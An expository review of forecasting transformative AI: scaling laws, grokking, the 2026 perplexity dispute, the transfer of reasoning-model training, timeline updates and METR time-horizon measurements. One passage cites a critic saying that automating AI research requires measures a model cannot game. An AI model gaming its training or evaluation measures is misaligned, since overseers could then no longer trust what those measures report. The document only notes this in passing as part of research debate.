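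The network fitted the training equations almost perfectly within about 1,000 training steps, but its answers to equations it had not seen were still close to guesses. Those answers began to improve after about 100,000 steps, and nearly all of them were right after about a million. Researchers would ordinarily have stopped training long before then. The delay grew quickly as the amount of training data was reduced, and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, greatly reduced how much data the network needed.

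Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) later helped explain the delay by working out the algorithm that a similar network had learned for addition modulo 113. The network turns each number into a set of waves and combines them with trigonometric identities. The researchers could then measure how much of this algorithm was in place at each point in training. It built up gradually while test accuracy was flat, and accuracy rose suddenly only later, when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the algorithm. So a smoothly changing quantity underlay this jump too, but the researchers could define it only after analysing the finished network.

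Vikrant Varma, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) explained why a network replaces its memorised solution with a general one. A general method needs the same parameter size however many equations it covers, whereas memorising needs larger parameters with each extra equation. With enough data, the general method needs smaller parameters, so weight decay slowly favours it. From this theory, they predicted that a network that had already grokked would lose the ability if training continued on a much smaller dataset, and in experiments it did.

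Grokking is weak evidence for sudden gains in leading systems. It depends on training on a small dataset hundreds or thousands of times over, whereas developers have trained language models mostly on fresh text. It also produces a sudden fall in test loss, which the loss curves of large models do not show. Shah's 2022 remark that grokking had almost no effect on what leading systems could do still looks right. However, developers who repeat their data more as text runs short will come somewhat closer to the conditions that produce grokking.

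Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed that a language model learns a huge number of separate skills, each fairly abruptly, in order of how much they reduce the loss, and that averaging over all of them produces a smooth power law. This fits Gwern's argument that the rarest and most valuable skills barely affect the loss. If the proposal is right, any particular skill could still improve suddenly while the total loss falls smoothly, including the skills that matter most for a forecast.

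### The Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to forecast transformative AI from loss without predicting separate abilities. Their method, the Direct Approach (2023), estimates how low a model's loss must be before nobody can tell its work from a human expert's. They reasoned that if a model can write scientific papers that are indistinguishable from real ones, it can do the intellectual work of science.

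The method starts from the Chinchilla formula. Subtracting the formula's constant from the loss leaves the reducible loss, which measures how far the model's predictions differ from the true distribution of human text. The reducible loss also measures how quickly an ideal judge, who knows both distributions, could tell that a person rather than the model wrote a text. With each token of human text the judge reads, the log-odds in favour of a human author rise, on average, by the reducible loss.

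At Chinchilla's compute, the reducible loss is about 0.24 under the original formula. To be 90% sure that a text came from the model, an ideal judge needs odds of nine to one. The natural logarithm of nine is 2.2, so the judge needs about 2.2/0.24, or nine, tokens. Human judges need many more, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiplied this number by a slowdown factor. If people needed ten times as many tokens as an ideal judge (an illustrative figure), the ideal judge would need 1,000 tokens to identify a model whose 10,000-token papers could just pass as human-written. That model's reducible loss would have to be 2.2/1,000, or 0.0022.

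The scaling law then gives the compute required, which is about 10^37 operations with the original Chinchilla formula and about 10^34 with Besiroglu's own 2024 correction of it. The correction hardly changed the practical advice on model size, but it cuts this requirement about 800-fold, equivalent to nearly three years of growth in effective compute at the rate Epoch AI has measured. To get a distribution rather than a single number, Barnett and Besiroglu drew the uncertain inputs, such as the slowdown factor and the length of the task, from ranges of plausible values. They then combined the result with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, much as Cotra had.

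They presented the compute requirement as an upper bound, since a system could transform the economy long before its writing became indistinguishable from a person's. But several assumptions could make it too low. A judge who can't tell the model's writing from a person's may also miss errors in it. In the example above, a full paper would still contain enough evidence for the ideal judge to identify the author at odds of billions to one, and some of that evidence might be scientific mistakes. Published papers also leave out most of the failed experiments and discarded ideas behind them, so a model could learn to imitate papers without learning how to do the research.

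The extrapolation is also very large. Under the corrected formula, the model in the example would need about 150 quadrillion tokens of fresh text, nearly 50,000 times the stock of public text that Nardo used. When the loss is close to the formula's constant, a small error in that constant changes the result a lot.

Barnett and Besiroglu have since turned to reinforcement learning. In 2025 they and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize to build simulated workplaces for training models this way. Their essay *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) argued that broad abilities would come from reinforcement learning across a very large number of such environments. Their upper bound on the compute that pretraining needs can still hold even if another route needs less. But the change implies that they would no longer watch the pretrained model's loss most closely.

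### From loss to benchmark scores

Researchers have tested the link between loss and scores on a smaller scale. The usual method first predicts a model's loss on the correct answers to a benchmark from its size and data, then fits a curve from that loss to accuracy. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI used it to predict the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from much smaller ones that took 1% as much compute to train. The predictions were within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests but less accurate on others.

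In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed published results on 46 tasks and found that scores followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In the others, scores stayed flat, jumped, fluctuated or got worse as models improved. Seemingly minor choices, such as which text researchers used to measure the loss, could change the trend.

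Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. In Epoch AI's 2023 study of benchmark performance, extrapolating over a tenfold increase in compute gave an average error of 6 percentage points for a whole collection of hard tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. Extrapolation is therefore better suited to milestones that depend on broad competence than to those that depend on a single missing ability. Transformative AI may be either kind, since automating research could require nearly every ability at once or could be held up by one weakness.

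All these experiments concern what a model can do after pretraining. Leading systems now also go through extensive reinforcement learning, and in late 2026 two companies published data showing how much difference this makes.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies track perplexity and agree on limits based on it. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems in mathematics, measured on part of the company's codebase that it kept out of training. Since the loss is −ln *p*, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%.

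Pachocki thinks pretraining gives a model its intelligence and later training brings it out. On this view, GPT-4's loss was low enough for useful step-by-step reasoning, and reasoning models came from developing an ability that was already there. OpenAI's later proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ", to be used with other evaluations.

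Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at each level of perplexity. He expects more transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. In a comment collected by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly said that nobody on Earth had predicted where on the scale each ability would appear.

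Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objected that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. As evidence, he compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives values from his charts, as listed by the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Each company measured loss on its own data, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company.

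| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
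| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. Among the newer models, lower loss has mostly gone with higher scores in 2026, which helps explain why Pachocki takes loss seriously. But reinforcement learning was improving over the same months, which weakens this evidence. As thezvi remarked of the mathematical results, when everything improves over time, a correlation with one measure doesn't show that it was the cause.

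Pachocki had already conceded, in his own list of the measure's weaknesses, that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases ability without lowering perplexity. The two men differ on how much this matters. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that a model gained in pretraining, its gains on any given base model should run out, and further progress would require lower loss. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 shows that there was a lot to bring out, but it doesn't show where the limit is.

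Kaplan also thought that developers could easily manipulate loss if it were used as a limit. A developer could make loss look worse by changing the last phase of pretraining, with little harm to the finished product, because customers do not choose models for their low loss. Forecasters would then lose a useful trend just as it began to matter for policy.

### A faster fall in loss

Log-perplexity in OpenAI's published figures also began falling faster in early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) for the research group METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan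 Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The faster fall in loss has had no visible effect on the capability indices. Abilities began to improve faster before that, while loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. OpenAI's loss hardly moved for much of that time. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer output. Techkoll explains that progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores when the loss changes little, though METR offers this only as a hypothesis.

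The cause of the faster fall matters more for a forecast than its size. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, which would make the speed temporary. OpenAI also attributes most of the faster fall to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI doing the research, although AI has contributed to the design of the latest models. A few people suspect a measurement problem. thezvi doubts this but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised it, and that the amount of held-out data is small.

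These explanations imply very different dates for reaching Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. If loss fell by 0.156 a year, it would enter the window in about two and a half months and reach the lower end in four, by March 2027. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would enter in spring 2028 and reach the lower end in spring 2029. Even a correct forecast would only give the date of a loss, because it isn't known which abilities would accompany that loss.

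Forecasts based on raw compute have a related problem, which is that they miss improvements in algorithms. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Much of the progress came from better algorithms, which are reflected in loss but not in a count of operations. Pachocki's measure is therefore better than training compute for predicting the strength of a pretrained model. Kaplan's index has the advantage for finished systems because it includes every stage of training, though nobody knows what score on it corresponds to transformative AI either.

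### Smooth and abrupt progress in a forecast

A forecaster can extend the trend in useful abilities and be fairly confident of the result if they improve smoothly, but the same trend supports a much wider range of dates if they arrive abruptly at unknown levels. Suppose one forecaster expects smooth progress and spreads the probability of reaching a milestone evenly from the start of 2032 to the start of 2038, while another expects abrupt progress and spreads it evenly from the start of 2027 to the start of 2043. Both have a median at the start of 2035, but the first gives no chance of arrival before 2030 or from 2040 onwards, while the second gives each a 3 in 16 chance, or about 19%.

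A forecaster who finds the two views equally plausible should give about 9% each to the early end and the late end. The late end matters because an ability can fail to appear when expected from the trend, as happened for several sizes of model on the test of word meanings. People who cite emergence as a reason for short timelines usually mention only the early end.

The evidence supports smooth progress in broad averages when compute grows about tenfold. It gives much less support for smooth progress in any single ability, or over the compute increases of ten billion times or more in the Direct Approach. Extrapolation is therefore much more reliable for forecasts of the next year or two than for forecasts of the 2030s.

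## Reasoning models and the dispute over generalisation, 2024–2026

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that month that the gains from bigger pretraining runs had levelled off. By then OpenAI had a second way to use compute to make models more capable, through a new kind of training. Over the next two years many forecasters moved their dates for transformative AI earlier, then later, then earlier again, and they disagreed about whether the new training mainly improves performance on tasks that a computer can check.

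### A second thing to scale

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and announced a successor, o3, that December. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. During training, the model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and developers adjust the parameters to make the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. Mathematics and coding suit this method because a program can compare a result with the known solution or run tests on the code.

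The forecaster Wildeford wrote in *GPT-5* that o3's first benchmark results were much better than people had expected, but that its later release was underwhelming. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), by the 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin, describes how timelines shortened. In January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away.

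OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored below o3 despite its lower loss, which made larger pretraining runs look like poor value. The result was only weak evidence that the scaling laws had failed, because those laws predict diminishing returns.

Reasoning models kept improving during 2025, mostly without larger training runs. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to 25% between January and October. On FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, the best score rose from about 10% to 25%. But success rates in simulated customer service remained below 40%.

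### Do the gains carry over?

According to Wiblin, reasoning models trained on checkable problems got much better at mathematics and coding in 2025, but still could not book a flight or organise an event. Developers had some reason to hope that the training would improve other work too, because earlier training to follow instructions had improved models at almost everything users asked for. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that the lack of transfer had lengthened his own timelines, because he had considered such transfer one plausible route to very fast progress.

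If gains from training on mathematics and coding problems carry over strongly to other work, developers can improve a model at management or original research by giving it more of those problems. If the gains carry over weakly, developers must build separate training for each kind of work, and progress will be slowest where nobody can write a reliable checker for the model's output.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and instruction-following. For most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields. The researchers then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, in two ways. Training it to imitate worked solutions often reduced its general abilities, while reinforcement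 learning produced gains that carried over well.

Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that transfer depends on the field. They assembled 92,000 checkable problems in six fields and compared training within a field with training on others. Models improved easily at mathematics, coding and science, which are common in pretraining text, when trained on other fields. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables only when trained on those tasks.

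Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. Their trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had many. This suggests that the training had mostly made the models more reliable at finding answers already within their reach. The result may not hold for leading systems. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning has let models do long software tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of thinking time.

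All three experiments used tasks whose answers could be scored automatically. They show that gains can spread from one field with checkable answers to another, but they do not show that gains spread to running a project or choosing a research direction.

### What scaling this training costs

If transfer is partial, more reinforcement learning might still make up for it, provided that developers can afford the computation. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published by the philosopher Toby Ord in October 2025, estimates how much more would be needed from two charts that OpenAI released with o1, which show scores on AIME, an American school mathematics contest. By Ord's reading, giving the model 100 times as much computation to think with raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the second slope is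 about half as steep, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 100², or 10,000, times as much training computation. A later chart for o3 roughly agrees, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord used estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as inference for the same improvement, so matching one of these steps would take a 1,000,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

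The early gains from scaling reinforcement learning were almost free because developers started with so little of it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase between o1 and o3 raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, as xAI suggested in July 2025 that it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that cheap scaling of reinforcement learning was nearly over.

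Epoch AI objected that Ord had read slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In a smaller experiment that Epoch AI cites, one method had more than twice the slope of another. If the slope on Ord's charts doubled, the million-fold increase would become a thousand-fold one, which is still expensive. A forecaster can hardly base a date on an estimate that varies so much.

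Thinking time has also become cheaper. An OpenAI model from April 2025 used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, while one from that December reached the same score with 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models.

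### Greenblatt's update of August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compared the year's progress with what he had expected. He also described how he had changed his probabilities for when AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development.

Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, driven by much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs. Such progress might have produced a time horizon of eight hours by August, meaning that models would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Instead, progress was only somewhat faster than before, and no model brought a very large jump. The time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days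 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, and o3 alone might account for the faster pace in 2025.

| Full automation of AI research | Start of 2025 | August 2025 | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.6 |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| 2033 or later | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |

Greenblatt gave the probabilities by the start of 2029 and of 2033, and the other figures are calculated from them. Read as an application of Bayes' rule, the last column shows that he treated the year's events as half as likely if automation comes before 2029 as they would be if it comes in the four years after. He moved half of the ten percentage points he took from the dates before 2029 to those four years. This fits his remark that steady, fairly fast progress made a plateau soon after GPT-4 less likely, even though it disappointed anyone hoping for a leap.

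The table also implies that if Greenblatt had given very fast progress in 2025 a 25% chance, seeing it would have had to raise his probability for the early dates from 25% to 55%, because 0.25 × 55% + 0.75 × 15% = 25%. Anyone who would have raised their probability much less after seeing such progress should also have lowered it less when the progress did not occur.

Some of the change came from judgement rather than evidence. Greenblatt thought there was about a 25% chance that models would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which would require the length of tasks they can do to double every 96 days. He expected fully automated research engineering about two years after that, and full automation of AI research a further three to eighteen months later. No result from 2025 measured those gaps, so his estimates of them rest on his judgement of how much of a researcher's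 job the benchmarks leave out.

One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reacting too strongly to a single release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap instead of as strong as possible. The objection has some force against people who treated GPT-5 as the end of scaling, but Greenblatt's trend covered every model released that year. He expected a doubling every 170 days. By July 2026, Wiblin was reporting a doubling every four months, which was faster than Greenblatt had expected but slower than his early dates seemed to require.

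### The case for longer timelines

That autumn, three well-known figures gave reasons for doubt that did not depend on any one model. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) records his prediction that making models 100 times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. He thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

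Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving research, had said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October that AGI was still a decade away. He thought the remaining problems were tractable but difficult. Agents could not keep learning from what people told them, and they used computers poorly. He had also learned from working on self-driving cars that each further step in reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the last.

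The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, had centred his own argument on learning on the job. In a June essay, Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he wrote that it was hard to get ordinary humanlike labour out of language models. Human employees become valuable by picking up context and learning from their mistakes over months, while a model begins each session with the same abilities. He guessed that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as people do.

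Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, turned this into an objection to short timelines. AI companies were paying for training environments that taught models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. Patel argued that this training would be pointless if a system that learns like a person were close, because such a system could pick up these skills at work. The spending is good evidence of what the companies expected of their next few models, but weaker evidence of when transformative AI will arrive, because a company might train these skills one by one just to have something to sell in the meantime.

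A more general reply to all three is that a system need not learn as efficiently as a person to transform research, if it can practise far more and run in many copies. Cotra had dropped the requirement for human-level learning efficiency in 2022, which was one reason her forecast dates moved earlier.

### Useful agents and Wiblin's reversal

Coding agents produced another surprise within weeks of Sutskever's interview. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, and over the winter many programmers found they could leave it to complete substantial projects. Karpathy, who had dismissed agents as "slop" in October, wrote in December that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He was writing about programming and did not give a new date for AGI in that remark.

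In January 2026, Wiblin recorded an explanation of why timelines had lengthened. A month later he added an update saying they were suddenly very short again. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), by a METR staff member, similarly reported that forecasts for software engineering made on 14 January already felt much too conservative.

Wiblin saw no breakthrough in continual learning or any of the other abilities that sceptics had called missing. He explained in July that models had become less likely to fail at each step, until delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it oneself. As with the 20-step answers, usefulness can jump while the underlying progress is steady. A forecaster who moves a date because agents have become useful may therefore be double-counting a trend already included in the forecast.

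In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) shortened his timelines by about a year between January and July. In January he would have been shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027, could imagine it in 2028 and found it plausible in 2029 or 2030. His reasons for the change included the usefulness of AI agents, Anthropic's reports of faster research and the industry's revenue. He also dropped much of his earlier worry about the cost of thinking time, because a Redwood Research analysis had found that AI completed software tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, even as the tasks got longer.

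The one development that lengthened his timelines was poor performance on messy work. He described several tests:

| Test | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Well-specified tasks from 44 professions | Graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 | Models made about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year before; a good human might make over $60,000 |
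| A month of product management or strategy work | The best model completed everything in about 3% of tasks |
| A real café in Stockholm | Its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |

The café's AI manager hired two baristas and obtained electricity and broadband, but it ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, and nobody ran a matching café under a human manager. AI graders had replaced the human graders in the test covering 44 professions.

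None of these results separates transfer from direct training. If models get better at running a shop, the skill may have come from training in mathematics and coding, or developers may have trained them on similar work. In January, Wiblin suspected that agents had improved through direct training. In July, he still did not know how large the spillovers were, or whether the gap between clean and messy tasks was widening. The source of a skill matters when forecasting performance in fields that nobody has trained models for, but not when a forecast depends only on whether models have the skill.

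### The mathematical results of 2026

The most striking results of the year were in mathematics. In May an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. The model was not specialised for mathematics. According to Wiblin, it worked methodically through possible approaches and succeeded with a technique from a distant branch of the subject.

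Wiblin counted this result as ambiguous, and said in July that he was a little surprised AI had not achieved more in mathematics. But in August OpenAI published ten proofs, and in the autumn one of its models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

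The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nobody could have read it in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, thezvi reports in *AI #196*. A legal or business plan of that length would have no comparable test, during training or afterwards.

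These results are strong evidence against the view that language models can only recombine familiar answers, and they show a demanding kind of generalisation, because nobody had a solution for the models to copy. But they are weak evidence about transfer to work without a checker, since people who expected weak transfer also expected models to do well at mathematics. Suppose a forecaster gives strong transfer a 30% chance, and thinks such proofs by the end of 2026 were 50% likely if transfer is strong and 40% likely if it is weak. Seeing the proofs raises the forecaster's estimate for strong transfer only to about 35%.

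Even within mathematics, the results are concentrated in proving statements. Ord (2026), in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, distinguishes this from finding a question worth asking and from opening a new field, as the inventors of probability theory did. There are far too many possible statements to consider one by one, so a good mathematician must find the interesting ones without generating the rest. In August, Ord found very little evidence that AI could do this, and noted that developers have no checkable reward for teaching it. He also argued that a yes-or-no question already contains all but one bit of the information in the theorem that answers it. But counting bits measures length more than difficulty, because a pointless conjecture can contain as many bits as a deep one.

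The later proofs fit Ord's distinction. Erdős and Riemann had posed their questions long before, and Alpöge has described guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude outpaced him near the end. Ord did not claim that the distinction would last, and said AI might take over the other activities very quickly.

### Patel's change of mind

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, drew a much stronger conclusion from mathematics. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, he wrote that he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

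Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that could solve a Millennium Prize problem but could not be his video editor. He argued that AI research resembles the part of mathematics at which models excel, without claiming that skill at proofs carries over to ordinary jobs. A company wants to know whether a new training method works, not why, so persistence and the ability to combine known ideas help a great deal. If AI becomes excellent at this research, it can discover the methods that produce broader abilities, including learning on the job. Patel can therefore keep his old objection to current models while moving his forecast earlier.

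The argument depends on how easily AI research can be checked. Cindy Wu, a critic, replied that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model cannot game. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as loss on held-out text or how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he had funded, in which better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better network designs did. The data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

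Kaplan's criticisms of loss as a measure make Wu's objection stronger than this reply suggests. Checking a research result can also be slow and expensive. The 2020 advice on model size misled developers for two years, even though it rested on careful measurements of loss. Unlike a Lean proof, a training method that is correct at one scale can be wrong at a larger one. AI research is probably easier to check than running a café but harder to check than mathematics, which supports an earlier date but not Patel's level of confidence.

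In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi welcomed the shorter timelines of November but thought that many people should have made these corrections months earlier.

The sceptics have changed their views less. In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin (2026) that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. Sutskever said the same month that his company was studying overlooked aspects of how the human brain works, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. Nvidia's investment will let the company increase its computing power tenfold within a year, so even a laboratory founded on new ideas needs large-scale computing to test them.

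Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had taken part in the 2023 dialogue on timelines, debated again in late November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. In 2023 he gave a later date, about 2063, for automating nearly all remote work, which should be an easier milestone.

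## The length of tasks AI can complete, and the forecasts built on it

Kokotajlo's early dates come largely from one series of measurements, which tracks how long a software task can be before AI usually fails at it. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the first version in March 2025. The series measures tasks by the hours they take a human, which most people understand more easily than a loss or a benchmark score. One chart can cover models as far apart as GPT-2 and the agents of 2026, and a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when AI will complete tasks long enough to resemble a job.

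### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data should be converted from one format to another, and write a program that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to get a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

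Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at these tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which a few very slow people raise less than they would an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

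The researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and the rest of the curve follows.

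| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1/200 of the 50% horizon | 99% |
| 1/30 | 95% |
| 1/5 | 80% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% |
| Twice as long | 36% |
| Ten times as long | 12% |

The first two rows are only extrapolations of the curve. METR does not report horizons for such high success rates because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon also has different chances of success on different two-hour tasks, rather than a 50% chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third,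 and had mixed results on the rest.

### Seven months, or four, or three

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues trusted this growth rate more than any single model's horizon. If their tasks were unusually easy for AI, every model's measured horizon would be too long, but the growth rate would hardly change.

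In January 2026 METR revised the measurements. It enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, fixed or removed faulty ones, and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
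| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Recent growth looked faster after the revision, although the models had not changed. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. A forecaster who shortened a timeline because of the 131-day figure was therefore responding partly to better measurement and partly to which tasks METR happened to have ready.

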